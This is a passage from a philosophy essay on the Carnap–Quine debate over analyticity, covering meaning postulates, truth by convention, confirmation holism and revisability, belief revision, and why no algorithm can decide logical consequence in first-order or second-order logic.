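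Carnap writes that including (8), which rules out married bachelors, among the postulates is "not a matter of knowledge but of decision." An author who wants the formal predicates to reflect English will be influenced by English usage, but usage often leaves the matter open. The everyday word "raven", for example, is rather vague, and Carnap sees no point in a statistical survey to find out whether it always entails "black". The author can give the predicate a meaning so strong that it can't apply to anything that isn't black. "Ravens are black" is then analytic, and a white bird that resembles a raven in every other way is not a raven. Or the author can choose a weaker meaning, which makes the sentence synthetic. The author may still firmly believe that all ravens are black and be greatly surprised by a white one. Carnap thinks logicians have no business telling the author which meaning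 to choose.

### Quine's objection to semantical rules

Carnap called the rules that govern truth in a formal language its semantical rules. In the fourth part of "Two Dogmas", published a year before Carnap's paper on postulates, Quine attacked the idea that such rules clarify analyticity. He thought the analytic/synthetic distinction was as hard to draw in a perfectly precise language as in ordinary language, whose vagueness philosophers often blamed for the difficulty. He wanted to understand "S is analytic for L" for any sentence S and any language L.

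Suppose the rules of a formal language, L₀, specify all of its analytic sentences. We then know which sentences are labeled analytic, but not what the label means, which is what we wanted explained. We could just as well call the class of these sentences K. Anyone can pick out other classes of L₀ sentences, M and N, for some purpose or none, and the rules don't explain why K, rather than M or N, is the class of analytic sentences.

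The rules of a formal language could avoid the word "analytic" and merely stipulate that certain sentences are true. Quine grants that we understand "true", so we could then call a sentence analytic if it is true according to the semantical rules. But if every correct statement that all the sentences of some class are true counted as a semantical rule, every truth would be analytic. So we need to know which of these statements are semantical rules, and Quine finds nothing to mark them except that they appear on a page under the heading "Semantical Rules".

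Unlike a natural language, a formal language could be defined as a pair whose second member is its set of semantical rules, so we could find the rules by looking there. Quine replies that we could more easily make the second member the set of analytic sentences. We could then read off the analytic sentences of any formal language without learning what they have in common. Alternatively, someone might explain the formal sentences by translating them into English. We would then recognize the analytic ones by recognizing that their translations are analytic, so this explanation relies on analyticity in English.

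In 1961 Quine added a comparison with the postulates of mathematics. Once someone has chosen a set of postulates, we can easily tell whether a sentence is one of them. But asking which truths of mathematics are postulates, when nobody has chosen any, is like asking "which points in Ohio are starting points". He accepted talk of semantical rules in the same relative sense, as when a teacher selects some truths to introduce beginners to a language. But another teacher may select others, and then no truth of the language is analytic to the exclusion of the rest.

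Carnap's own mathematics gives this comparison some support. His inductive logic assigns a number to how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. If each of Jack's four state-descriptions has a weight of 1/4, "Jack is married" starts at 1/2. If the author adopts (8) as a postulate, state-description 1 drops out, the other three rise to 1/3 each, and "Jack is married" falls to 1/3. If the author instead adopts no postulate, but a search of the marriage registers establishes that no bachelor is married, the support for "Jack is married" given that evidence is 1/4 divided by 3/4, again 1/3. Carnap proves that the two procedures always agree. A postulate therefore affects every calculation exactly as a well-established fact would, as long as nobody revises it. The postulate differs from the fact in how the author intends to use the words, for instance on meeting a white raven, and the formal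 system doesn't record that intention.

### What Carnap did not define

Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus's 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Carnap vs. Quine on the Analytic-Synthetic Distinction*, contains the fullest recent defense of Carnap. They grant that he never defined "analytic" for all formal languages at once, though he had hoped to in the 1930s and early 1940s. By 1950 he considered that hope rash. But he did define the term exactly for almost every particular language he built, and they argue that he needed nothing more. They compare him to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, whose work is no less respected because he defined "true" only for particular formal languages.

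The comparison with Tarski is weaker than it looks because Carnap has no similar test for his definitions of "analytic". A definition of "true" must count "Snow is white" as true exactly when snow is white, and must do the same for every other sentence. This condition applies to all languages, so it ties Tarski's separate definitions to one notion. Carnap has no such condition, and if two authors adopt different postulates for "raven", neither has made a mistake. Leitgeb and Carus are right that Carnap's definitions are formally in order, but Quine was asking what notion they define.

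### Stipulation and convention

In *Carnap and logical truth*, written in early 1954 for a volume on Carnap, Quine (1960) agreed that scientists lay down postulates, and do so "again and again", but denied that a sentence keeps any special status from the act that introduced it. Suppose that a society of ornithologists votes to make "Ravens are black" a postulate, and that two generations later its successors have lost the minutes but accept the same sentences and make the same predictions. If the postulate is still a rule of meaning for them, that must be because of how they now treat it, not because of the vote. Quine did not deny that the vote could make the sentence true. As late as 1986, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy*, he called stipulation "unproblematic as a source of truth".

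Quine had explored stipulation much earlier, in *Truth by Convention* (1936). He showed that someone can stipulate a few general truths about "later than" and so make it true by convention that if Pompey died later than Brutus, and Brutus later than Caesar, then Pompey died later than Caesar. This is very close to what Carnap did with "warmer" sixteen years afterwards. But the same person can go on to "body", "mass" and "energy", making one part of physics after another true by convention, while remaining free to withdraw any of it when observations make that convenient. If logic and mathematics are conventional only in the sense that someone could set them up in this way, then so is every other science.

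The same paper contains an argument about logic itself, which matters here because Carnap's definition relies on the phrase "follows logically". Many positivists held that logic, too, is true by convention. There are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody can adopt them one at a time. People would have to adopt general conventions and derive the particular truths from them. Soames (2012), in *The Place of Quine in Analytic Philosophy*, illustrates the problem with a short derivation:

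1. By convention, all sentences of the form "S or not S" are true.
2. "Los Angeles is in California or it isn't" is a sentence of that form.
3. So "Los Angeles is in California or it isn't" is true.

To get from 1 and 2 to 3, we have to know the logical principle that if all Fs are G and *a* is an F, then *a* is G. We could add a convention that all sentences of this form are true. But to apply it to this case, we must note that the case has that form and conclude that it is true, which is another inference from "all" to one instance. Applying any further convention would require the same kind of inference. As Quine put it, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

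Soames adds an objection that Quine didn't make. We know that a community has adopted a convention by observing the community. If our knowledge of 3 rested on knowing such a convention, it would rest on experience and so would not be a priori, contrary to what the positivists wanted.

Historians disagree about whom Quine was arguing against. Soames thinks it was Carnap. Morris, in *Quine against Lewis (and Carnap) on Truth by Convention*, argues that it was the Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis, and that Quine only later came to think the criticisms applied to Carnap as well. Leitgeb and Carus think Carnap could have accepted the argument, since he never denied that people must already grasp some rules to apply explicit ones.

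Quine saw that the regress could be avoided, since people may follow conventions in their behavior before anyone puts them into words, just as they speak grammatically before anyone writes a grammar. He conceded that this account fits what we actually do. But he objected that a convention nobody announces is hard to tell apart from a firm habit of belief, so the word "convention" might become "an idle label".

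Jared Warren defends this way out in *Logical Conventionalism*. He takes the conventions of logic to be rules of inference that speakers follow, mostly without ever stating them. The rules for "and", for example, let us infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer A and B separately from "A and B". Someone who reasons this way doesn't have to apply a general statement about all sentences to the case in hand, so the regress never starts. Warren answers the charge that such conventions are idle by saying that a reasonable theory of rule-following will distinguish following a rule from merely finding a sentence obvious, and he believes that such a theory can be given in scientific terms.

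Critics have tried to restart the regress with derived rules. The inference from "A and B" to "B and A" isn't a basic rule, but it follows from the basic rules, since we can infer B, infer A, and then combine them in the new order. The critics say that this "follows" is a logical connection that no convention created. Warren answers that a speaker indirectly follows the derived rules through the same dispositions by which she follows the basic ones. This seems a good reply, because the derivation describes a connection within a single practice, and the speaker can reason correctly without using that description.

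Warren's view does not answer the question about "raven". He remarks that if he stipulates that "dog" means cat and goes on talking as before, he has changed no meanings, so a rule gets its force from a regularity in use. But people who have always lived among black ravens may infer "black" from "raven" as readily as "unmarried" from "bachelor", and we need a reason to call only one of these regularities a rule of meaning. Warren can avoid the problem for logic because he strictly needs only a list of logical words, such as "and", "not" and "all", though he prefers a theory of what makes a word logical. There is no agreed list for the rest of the vocabulary.

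### Judging postulates by their use

Carnap didn't think he owed anyone such a reason. In 1951 Quine presented his criticisms to the philosophy department at the University of Chicago, where Carnap taught. The philosopher Howard Stein was in the audience and reports Carnap's answer from memory in *Was Carnap Entirely Wrong, After All?* (1992). Carnap said that he and Quine did not disagree about any fact, only about whether science would gain more from specially constructed languages or from gradually refining everyday language. He suggested that people pursue both programs, and said that if he and Quine could live for two hundred years, they could agree on which had done better. Stein recalls that Quine happily accepted this description, and says he never understood why Quine went on arguing as if the distinction itself were untenable.

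Some evidence supports Carnap's side of the wager. Leitgeb and Carus mention that the logician Richard Montague and the linguist Barbara Partee later used versions of meaning postulates to describe the semantics of natural languages. They also discuss a proposal by the philosopher of science Michael Friedman that a theory's analytic sentences are those scientists must presuppose before they can state or test its empirical claims. For example, nobody could formulate Newton's law of gravitation without the calculus, or test it without the laws of motion. Sorting sentences this way seems to reveal something about how physics works. The example doesn't fit perfectly, though, because Stein later showed that Newton's laws of motion taken together have some weak empirical consequences, which analytic sentences should not have. Leitgeb and Carus suggest replacing the laws with defining clauses without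 such consequences.

Stein agrees with Quine that calling a sentence analytic doesn't explain how we know it, though Carnap never quite gave up the hope that it would. Stein thinks the nature of mathematical knowledge looks more mysterious now than it did in earlier centuries, partly because logicians have found that "logically trivial" truths can be far from trivial. That leaves the distinction as a tool for organizing a theory. Leitgeb and Carus also describe it this way, and compare an author's choice of postulates with a mathematician's choice of definitions. One textbook defines a continuous function by a condition on small distances and proves a theorem about limits, while another starts from the limits and proves the condition on distances, and both are correct. The same example would also support Quine's point about Ohio.

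Given postulate (8), a program can determine whether "Bachelors are unmarried" is analytic in Jack's language by checking only three state-descriptions, and no one can dispute the result. Languages with infinitely many individuals make the search much harder, but the definition still determines exactly which sentences follow. But if we give the program a list of every sentence the author accepts, including "No bachelor is married" and "No raven is white", without marking which are postulates, it cannot work out which postulates the author chose, because many different choices are compatible with the list. The author would have to supply that information, and on Carnap's view could properly justify the choice as the most convenient.

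## Can any sentence be given up in the light of experience?

An author's reaction to a surprise, such as Carnap's white raven, might show which of the sentences she accepts are rules of meaning. If "Ravens are black" is such a rule, it seems no observation should make her drop it. The logical positivists' theory of meaning made this idea precise, and Quine attacked that theory in the last two parts of "Two Dogmas".

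### The second dogma

According to the verification theory, the meaning of a sentence is the method of confirming or disconfirming it by experience. For example, wet streets count in favor of "It rained last night", and dry streets count against it. Two sentences are synonymous if the same experiences count for and against both. On this theory, an analytic sentence is one that every experience confirms. Quine concedes that if the theory were acceptable, analyticity would be "saved after all".

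The theory works only if each sentence has its own range of confirming experiences. Quine calls the belief that each sentence has one a form of reductionism, the second of his two dogmas. In its strongest form, reductionism is the view that every meaningful sentence can be translated into a sentence about immediate experience. Carnap attempted such translations in a 1928 book, starting from sensory experiences, logic and set theory. He treated points of space and time as groups of four numbers, and proposed to assign qualities such as colors to them so that the resulting world would be as "lazy" as experience allows.

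Quine thought Carnap's construction was a good simplified picture of what scientists do, but not a translation of sentences about the world into sentences about experience. Carnap's rules govern the distribution of colors over all the points together, and that distribution changes as experience grows. The rules don't translate the single sentence "Red is at point x, y, z, t", because the words "is at" remain undefined. Carnap later gave up the project. Many empiricists kept the weaker belief that each sentence has one set of possible experiences that would make it more likely and another that would make it less likely.

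Quine thinks the two dogmas are "at root identical" because both assume that the truth of each sentence can be divided into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from the world. A sentence would then be analytic when the world's part is zero. Truth does depend on both, since "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" meant "begat". Quine agrees that science as a whole depends on both language and experience, but he denies that we can separate the two parts one sentence at a time.

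### The thermometer

His reason comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued early in the twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. Suppose a student wants to test whether water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at normal air pressure. She heats a flask and expects her mercury thermometer to read 100. Her prediction depends on at least five assumptions:

- H: Water boils at 100 degrees at normal pressure.
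- A1: The flask contains pure water.
- A2: The air pressure in the room is normal.
- A3: Mercury expands evenly as it warms, and the maker marked the scale correctly.
- A4: The student read the scale correctly.

The thermometer reads 97. H and A1 to A4 together imply a reading of 100, so at least one of them is false, but logic doesn't determine which. If the laboratory is at an altitude of 900 meters, the false one is probably A2, and nobody would think of revising H. A3 is itself a physical claim, which someone had to test with other instruments and assumptions.

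This is confirmation holism, the view that sentences are tested against the evidence together, not one by one. Mueller, in *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction*, infers from it that every assumption used in the prediction is open to revision, and that choosing which one to drop takes a judgment that neither logic nor the observation supplies. But the judgment need not be arbitrary. If the student checked a barometer and it read well below normal, that would be a good reason to blame A2.

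Quine extended the point to all knowledge. The student also used arithmetic and logic to work out her prediction, so they belong on the list with the mercury. Quine compared our beliefs, from geography to logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges, and said that the unit of empirical significance is "the whole of science". Mueller notes that Quine later retracted that last phrase as an exaggeration. The student's prediction about the boiling point, for example, does not depend on the date of Caesar's death.

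Logic raises a special difficulty. We used modus tollens, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", to show that H and A1 to A4 are exposed. Critics whom Mueller reports find it hard to see how an argument of that form could ever give us grounds for rejecting modus tollens. But Quine's own example is a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, according to which "S or not S" is true for every sentence S. A physicist could drop that law while still using modus tollens. So the objection may protect a small core of logic from revision, but not everything that logicians have counted as logical truth.

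### Two claims about revision

Quine draws two conclusions, which are easy to run together:

(9) We can hold any sentence true, whatever happens, if we change enough of our other beliefs.

(10) There is no sentence that we might not someday give up.

Quine defends (9), the claim that any sentence can be held true whatever happens, by pointing out that even someone who seems to see a counterexample can say they are hallucinating. For (10), the claim that no sentence is immune to revision, he cites proposals to revise the law of excluded middle, and asks how this would differ in principle from the shift by which Einstein superseded Newton.

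Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, explains how the two claims threaten the distinction. If analytic sentences are those we can hold true whatever happens, then by (9) every sentence is analytic. If they are those we can never give up, then by (10) no sentence is. Chalmers adds that both claims must be about what people can do rationally. A sufficiently stubborn person could hold on to any sentence, and a confused one could reject any, but nothing about meaning follows from that.

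### Kinetic energy and robot cats

Putnam looked for actual and imaginary cases in which people give up a sentence that had seemed true by definition. Before Einstein, physicists treated "kinetic energy" as short for "half the mass times the square of the velocity", or ½mv². Einstein required the laws of physics to keep the same form for observers moving at different constant velocities, and the old formula didn't survive this requirement. In relativity the energy of a moving body is

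E = mc² + ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

where c is the speed of light. The term mc² is the energy the body has at rest, so the kinetic energy is everything after it. At everyday speeds the difference from ½mv² is far too small to notice, but at half the speed of light the old formula is too low by about a fifth.

According to Tsou's *Putnam's Account of Apriority and Scientific Change* (2010), Putnam allows that physicists may have introduced ½mv² by stipulation and Newton's law of gravitation by generalizing from observations. But later physicists used both formulas in the same way. They relied on them in many experiments without testing either, and when a result was wrong, they blamed something else. Putnam calls such sentences framework principles. A successful rival theory can overthrow them, but no single experiment can. He therefore regards them as a priori relative to the physics of their time,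 but denies that anything is a priori relative to every possible body of knowledge.

The case supports (10) for scientific definitions, even those that began as stipulations. Putnam does not extend this conclusion to "All bachelors are unmarried". The word "energy" occurs in many laws, so physicists can drop one of them and still be talking about energy. But "bachelor" has a single criterion, and if we drop it, nothing else determines what the word applies to.

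Putnam's other case is (11).

(11) All cats are animals.

Suppose we discover that the furry creatures in our houses are, and always have been, robots controlled from Mars, while all the other creatures we know are organic. Putnam thinks we would conclude that cats are not animals. If he is right, (11) was never analytic, even though it resembles "All pediatricians are doctors", because the word "cat" applies to those creatures, whatever they turn out to be. The dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* asks how this fits with the view of Kripke's followers that cats are necessarily animals. One answer is that the robot story is possible as far as our knowledge goes, but isn't a way cats could have been, which would make (11) another truth like "Water is H2O". The dissertation describes this as puzzling, since we already know that cats aren't robots. Putnam's verdict is also less certain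 than the history of physics, because some people might say instead that there had never been any cats, only things that looked like them.

### Giving up a belief or changing a word

People who disagree about the robots may be disagreeing only about the word "cat", and Grice and Strawson base their reply to (10) on this possibility. We may stop accepting a sentence because we have changed our minds about the facts or because its words have come to mean something else. If "bachelor" came to mean "sociable man", people would rightly reject "All bachelors are unmarried", but they wouldn't have discovered that their grandparents were wrong. An analytic sentence is then one that we can't give up without changing what it means, so Grice and Strawson can accept (10) and keep the distinction. They also allow that in some scientific cases it may be pointless to ask which kind of change took place,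 and kinetic energy may well be such a case.

Grice and Strawson make a similar repair to the verification theory. On their amended account, two sentences are synonymous if the same experiences confirm both to the same degree, given the same assumptions about other sentences. This correctly treats "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" as different in meaning. If we assume that every creature with one organ has the other, the same evidence supports both descriptions, but without that assumption an X-ray can support one and not the other. However, the account needs a limit on which assumptions are allowed. If we may assume that half of all bachelors are married, a photograph of Jack's wedding is strong evidence against "Jack is an unmarried man" and little or no evidence against "Jack is a bachelor", so the account treats the two sentences as different in meaning. To exclude that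 assumption, we would have to know already that "Bachelors are unmarried" is analytic. Grice and Strawson say that they aren't trying to defend the account or state it precisely.

Quine could make the same complaint about their reply to (10), since it relies on the notion of meaning. He could also ask for a principled way to tell when a word has changed its meaning. Chalmers thinks this second challenge deserves an answer and uses probability theory to give one. A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a sentence, from 0 to 1. A conditional credence, cr(S|E), is her confidence in S supposing that E is true, and it equals her credence in "S and E" divided by her credence in E. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, when she learns E and nothing else, her new credence in S should equal her old cr(S|E).

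In Chalmers's example, Fred accepts B, "All bachelors are untidy". He then learns E, that a certain unmarried man of 25 keeps a tidy apartment. "He's no bachelor," says Fred. "Bachelors must be over 30." He still accepts B. We can apply the test by comparing Fred with an imaginary brother, George, who says exactly the same thing. Before learning E, each had the following credences.

| Combination | Fred | George |
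|---|---|---|
| B true, E true | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| B true, E false | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| B false, E true | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| B false, E false | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Both men began with a credence of 0.80 in B and 0.15 in E. George had always used "bachelor" only for men over 30, so a tidy man of 25 was irrelevant to B, and George's cr(B|E) was 0.12/0.15, or 0.80. If his credence in B is still 0.80 after he learns E, he has followed the rule without changing what he means by B. For Fred, a tidy unmarried man was a tidy bachelor, so his cr(B|E) was 0 and he should have dropped B on learning E. If he keeps it at 0.80, either he is irrational or B no longer means what it did.

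Claim (9) therefore fails, Chalmers argues, if we add "without irrationality or change of meaning". It would require that cr(S|E) is never low for any sentence and any evidence, but Fred's is 0. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout for Chalmers's later book, applies the same test to the cats. Suppose someone is almost certain of (11), but has a credence of only 0.02 in it supposing the robot story is true. If she then learns that the story is true and drops (11), she is following her earlier credences, so the meaning of "cat" hasn't changed and (11) was never analytic for her. If her conditional credence was 0.95, because she would have said that such robots aren't cats, then dropping (11) involves a change of meaning or irrationality. To defend (10) without changes of meaning, Quine would need to show that for every sentence, some evidence makes its conditional credence low. Chalmers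 doesn't think this is obviously false, but sees no good grounds for it.

### Does the test assume what it should explain?

The test is progress because it doesn't mention synonymy or analyticity, but its result is always "irrational or changed". A program could store Fred's credences, do the division and report that 0.80 is not 0, but the same numbers would describe a Fred who has redefined "bachelor" and a Fred who irrationally refuses to admit he was wrong about bachelors. To tell them apart, we have to decide whether he still means the same thing by the word. The test also needs the words in E, such as "unmarried" and "tidy", to keep their meanings, and it can't check this independently. Chalmers lists both objections in the handout and concedes that he has not explained the a priori in "wholly independent terms", partly because the notion of an ideally rational credence may depend on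 it.

The history of physics is a harder case for the test than Fred. If Putnam is right, a physicist in 1850 would have kept ½mv² whatever experiments showed, so his credence in the formula was high conditional on every experimental result he could imagine. The test then implies that his successors, who gave up the formula, either changed the meaning of "kinetic energy" or were irrational. But they had a theory that nobody had thought of in 1850. Chalmers can answer that an ideal reasoner would have considered relativity all along. That may be so, but the result of the test then depends on what an ideal reasoner would have thought, not on anything about the physicists.

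Some philosophers reject the rule itself. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that conditional credences should sometimes change when learning that E is true also changes our view of *how* it is true. If so, a rational person could fail the test without changing what she means. Chalmers could reply that she has learned more than E, and that the calculation should use everything she learned. *Quinean Updates* defends Quine more directly, arguing that Chalmers's criticisms of both (9) and (10) fail.

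Another defense of (9) is that conditionalization restricts how a person moves from old credences to new ones but doesn't say which credences to start with. Someone who began with enough distrust of his own eyes could follow the rule perfectly and still keep B after seeming to see any number of tidy bachelors. Something is surely wrong with him, but conditionalization doesn't show what it is, so to call him irrational, Chalmers also needs a standard for reasonable starting credences.

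### Ranking beliefs by firmness

Quine explains the difference between the center and the edge of the fabric of our beliefs without mentioning meaning. A sentence is near the edge if we would be likely in practice to revise it in response to particular experiences. We can imagine experiences that would make us give up "There are brick houses on Elm Street" and a few related sentences while keeping the rest. No particular experience bears on a law of physics in this way. Quine attributes these habits of revision to our tendency to disturb the whole system as little as possible.

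In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a mathematical theory of such choices, now called AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying legal codes, where repealing a provision may achieve nothing if the remaining provisions still imply it. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. Before accepting a new sentence that contradicts the set, the person must remove enough sentences that the rest are consistent with it. There are usually several ways to do this, as there were with the thermometer, and logic alone does not determine which to use.

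Gärdenfors and Makinson later added a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, in which sentences that a person would give up more reluctantly rank higher. The ranking has to respect logic. If A implies B, then B ranks at least as high as A, because the person can't give up B and keep A. "A and B" ranks exactly as high as the lower of the two, because giving up either is enough to give up the conjunction.

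Suppose Ann believes "All ravens are black" with rank 3 and "The bird in the garden is a raven" with rank 2. She hasn't seen the bird. She believes it is black only because this follows from her other two beliefs, so this belief also has rank 2. Then she sees that the bird is white. She has to give up one of her premises, and since the general sentence ranks higher, she concludes that the bird is not a raven. If the ranks were reversed, she would conclude that not all ravens are black.

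Ann's choice is what Carnap would expect of someone who had made "black" part of the meaning of "raven". But we would expect the same choice from someone who has no such rule and is extremely confident about ravens but less confident about birds she hasn't seen. Both people have the same ranking. We also can't find the rules of meaning by looking near the top of the ranking, since "There have been black dogs" may rank as high as "No bachelor is married", or higher. We could call every sentence above some rank analytic, but the choice of rank would be arbitrary.

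AGM gives a separate place only to the logical truths, which rank above all other sentences and which no revision can remove. In this respect it is more conservative than Quine, who thought that even logic was open to revision. AGM can also accommodate Carnap's view, because it allows "follows logically" to include more than ordinary logic. Whoever sets up the theory can add postulate (8), that no bachelor is married, to the logic itself. The postulate then ranks with the logical truths and no evidence can remove it, but only because someone put it there before any evidence came in.

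## Once the meaning rules are fixed, can a machine decide what follows from them?

Once the meaning postulates are agreed on, we can set aside Quine's question of what makes them rules of meaning and ask which other sentences they make analytic. On Carnap's definition, a sentence is analytic if it follows logically from the postulates, meaning it is true under every interpretation that makes all the postulates true. An interpretation specifies which individuals there are and which of them each predicate applies to. Jack's language had one individual, so a program could check every interpretation. Carnap's postulates for "warmer than" are true under interpretations with two individuals, two million, or infinitely many, and no program can check them all.

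### Searching for a proof

Logicians get around this by looking for finite proofs in which a machine can check every step, like those in Frege's concept-script. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", where "all" and "some" range over individuals. In 1929 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that a sentence of this logic has a proof exactly when it is true under every interpretation. This is his completeness theorem, which Bezhanishvili and Moss, in *Undecidability of First-Order Logic*, say people often neglect in favor of his better-known incompleteness theorems.

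If the list of postulates is finite, we can join them with "and" into a single sentence P. Then S follows from P exactly when "If P, then S" has a proof. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine that finds every such proof. A proof is a finite series of choices about the next step, and we can number all the possible series, so the machine can work through them in order. If S follows from P, the machine eventually reaches a proof of "If P, then S" and stops. Otherwise, it searches forever. A question like this is semi-decidable, because an algorithm can confirm every "yes" but may never stop when the answer is "no".

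We could search for a proof of "If P, then not S" at the same time. Turing pointed out that if one of the two proofs always existed, the double search would always stop. But neither "Jack is married" nor its negation follows from postulate (8), that no bachelor is married. On Carnap's definition, the sentences with neither proof are the synthetic ones. So the double search stops for every sentence that is true or false by meaning and runs forever on synthetic ones.

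To catch some of these, the program can also look for counterexamples, which are interpretations that make P true and S false. It can go through all the interpretations with one individual, then all those with two, and so on. Not every counterexample is finite, however. Take Carnap's two postulates, that nothing is warmer than itself and that if x is warmer than y and y is warmer than z, then x is warmer than z. Now consider:

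(12) There is something than which nothing is warmer.

If there are finitely many things, (12) is true. Suppose we start with any of them and keep moving to something warmer for as long as we can. We can never return to a thing we have already visited, since by the second postulate it would then be warmer than itself, so we must eventually reach a thing that nothing is warmer than. But (12) doesn't follow from the postulates. If we take the individuals to be the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and interpret "warmer than" as "greater than", both postulates are true and (12) is false. The program will therefore find neither a proof nor a finite counterexample, though a person can see the answer in a minute. It would get (12) right if we added the numbers to its stock of examples, but that leaves open whether a better program could get every case right.

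### Describing a machine in postulates

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a program that decides what follows logically from given statements, and called this "the main problem of mathematical logic". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such program exists. Turing found a question about machines that no machine can answer, and showed that such a program could be used to answer it.

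A Turing machine works on an endless tape divided into squares. It has a finite number of states and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current state determine which symbol it writes there, whether it stays or moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing asked whether a given machine ever prints a 0. Later authors usually ask whether it ever halts, which makes the argument a little shorter.

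Suppose a program T could decide, for any machine and any input, whether the machine eventually halts. We could then build a machine D that takes the description of a machine M and uses T to find out whether M halts when given its own description. D runs forever if T outputs yes and halts if T outputs no. When D is given its own description, it halts exactly when T outputs that it doesn't, so T is wrong about D. No program can decide halting even for just the machines that start with a blank tape, since we can always build a machine that first writes the input and then runs the original machine on it.

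Next, Bezhanishvili and Moss use a grid to describe a machine in first-order postulates. The bottom row is the tape at the start, the next row up is the tape one moment later, and so on. The individuals are the cells of the grid. Each cell x has a cell to its right, right(x), one to its left, and one directly above it, later(x), which is the same tape square a moment later.

Consider a machine with three states, Start, Second and Halted. In Start, on a blank square, it writes "a", moves right and goes into Second. In Second, on a blank square, it writes "b", stays there and goes into Halted. The main postulates are these:

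1. In the bottom row every cell is blank, and the machine is on the cell o, in state Start, and on no other cell.
2. If the machine is on x in state Start and x is blank, then later(x) contains "a" and the machine is on right(later(x)) in state Second.
3. If the machine is on x in state Second and x is blank, then later(x) contains "b" and the machine is on later(x) in state Halted.
4. If the machine is not on x, then later(x) contains the same symbol as x.
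5. For every x, later(right(x)) is the same cell as right(later(x)).

A few more postulates ensure that each cell has only one symbol, that moving right from o never leads back to o, and that the machine is never on a cell unless it started there or one of its rules took it there. Let H be the sentence "For some x, the machine is on x in state Halted", which we can derive as follows. By 1, the machine is on o in state Start and o is blank, so by 2 it is on right(later(o)) in state Second. To use postulate 3, we need to know that this cell is blank. The cell right(o) is blank and the machine isn't on it, so by 4 later(right(o)) is blank too, and by 5 that cell is right(later(o)). By 3, the machine is on the cell above it in state Halted, and H follows.

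A machine that halts after a million steps has a similar derivation with about a million stages. If a machine never halts, H does not follow from its postulates. For example, if we change the second rule so that our machine moves right after writing "b" and goes back into Start, it will write "ababab" forever. Its history, written out row by row, is an interpretation in which all the new postulates are true and H is false. So H follows from a machine's postulates exactly when the machine halts. Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey (2012), in *The Undecidability of First-Order Logic*, state the result in the same form, with a set of sentences that implies a further sentence exactly when the machine halts.

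We can write out the postulates mechanically, by copying them from the machine's table of rules without running it. So if some algorithm could decide, for any finite list of postulates and any sentence, whether the sentence follows, we could use it to decide whether any given machine halts. Since no algorithm can decide halting for every machine, no such algorithm exists.

The proof shows that no Turing machine can decide what follows, but we need a further reason to conclude that no algorithm can. Turing gave one by considering a person who calculates with pencil and paper. The person can be in only finitely many states of mind, attends to a few symbols at a time and makes notes to assist a limited memory. A Turing machine can imitate all of this. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, used a quite different definition of calculation, and Turing added an appendix showing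 that the two definitions cover the same cases. This agreement is a large part of why logicians accept both.

### No algorithm sorts the sentences

Church's and Turing's results imply that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is analytic by Frege's definition, even in first-order logic with a finite list of definitions. The logical truths alone are already undecidable, because "If P, then H" is a logical truth exactly when H follows from P. Church noted that the problem stays unsolvable even for sentences that begin with three occurrences of "there is something", continue with any number of occurrences of "for everything", and contain no other quantifiers.

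Adding postulates sometimes helps. Suppose we add to the rules for "warmer than" that one of any two things is warmer, that between any two things in warmth there is a third, and that nothing is warmest or coldest. Then for every sentence built from "warmer than", "is the same thing as" and the logical words, either the sentence or its negation follows from the rules. Turing's double search now always stops, and it shows that the negation of (12) is analytic. But no sentence in this vocabulary is synthetic any longer.

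### Frege's stronger logic

Frege's own logic was stronger than first-order logic. His definition of "ancestor" refers to every hereditary property, and first-order logic cannot express "every property". In second-order logic, "all" and "some" can range over properties as well as individuals. Frege introduced second-order logic in his *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019).

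Second-order logic can describe the natural numbers completely, mainly by using the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction and the rules that 0 comes after no number and that different numbers have different successors are true together only under interpretations that have the same structure as the series 0, 1, 2 and so on. First-order postulates for the numbers always allow other interpretations, such as one that adds individuals to the usual series that we never reach by counting from 0.

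Because of this strength, the second-order logical truths are not even semi-decidable. The argument has four steps.

1. Let A be a second-order sentence that describes the natural numbers, with addition and multiplication. Every interpretation that makes A true has the form of the natural numbers.
2. So for any sentence S of arithmetic, "If A, then S" is true under every interpretation exactly when S is true of the numbers.
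3. Suppose a program could confirm every second-order logical truth. We could run it on "If A, then S" and "If A, then not S" at once. Either S or its negation is true of the numbers, so one of the two runs would stop, and we would have decided S.
4. If we code machines and their steps as numbers, as Gödel's work taught logicians to do, some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when a given machine halts. So the program would let us decide whether any machine halts, which is impossible.

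If a program could decide second-order logic, it could settle whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, without any number theory. Bezhanishvili and Moss write out a second-order sentence that is true under some interpretation if and only if there are infinitely many such pairs.

The result creates a problem for Frege's definition, which appeals to proof. If we fix a list of second-order axioms and rules, the sentences with proofs are still semi-decidable, because Turing's machine can search through the proofs as before. But no such list proves exactly the sentences that are true under all interpretations, since those sentences would then be semi-decidable too. In first-order logic, Gödel's completeness theorem ensures that the provable sentences are the same as those true under every interpretation. In second-order logic the two sets differ, so we have to choose whether "analytic"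 means provable or true under every interpretation.

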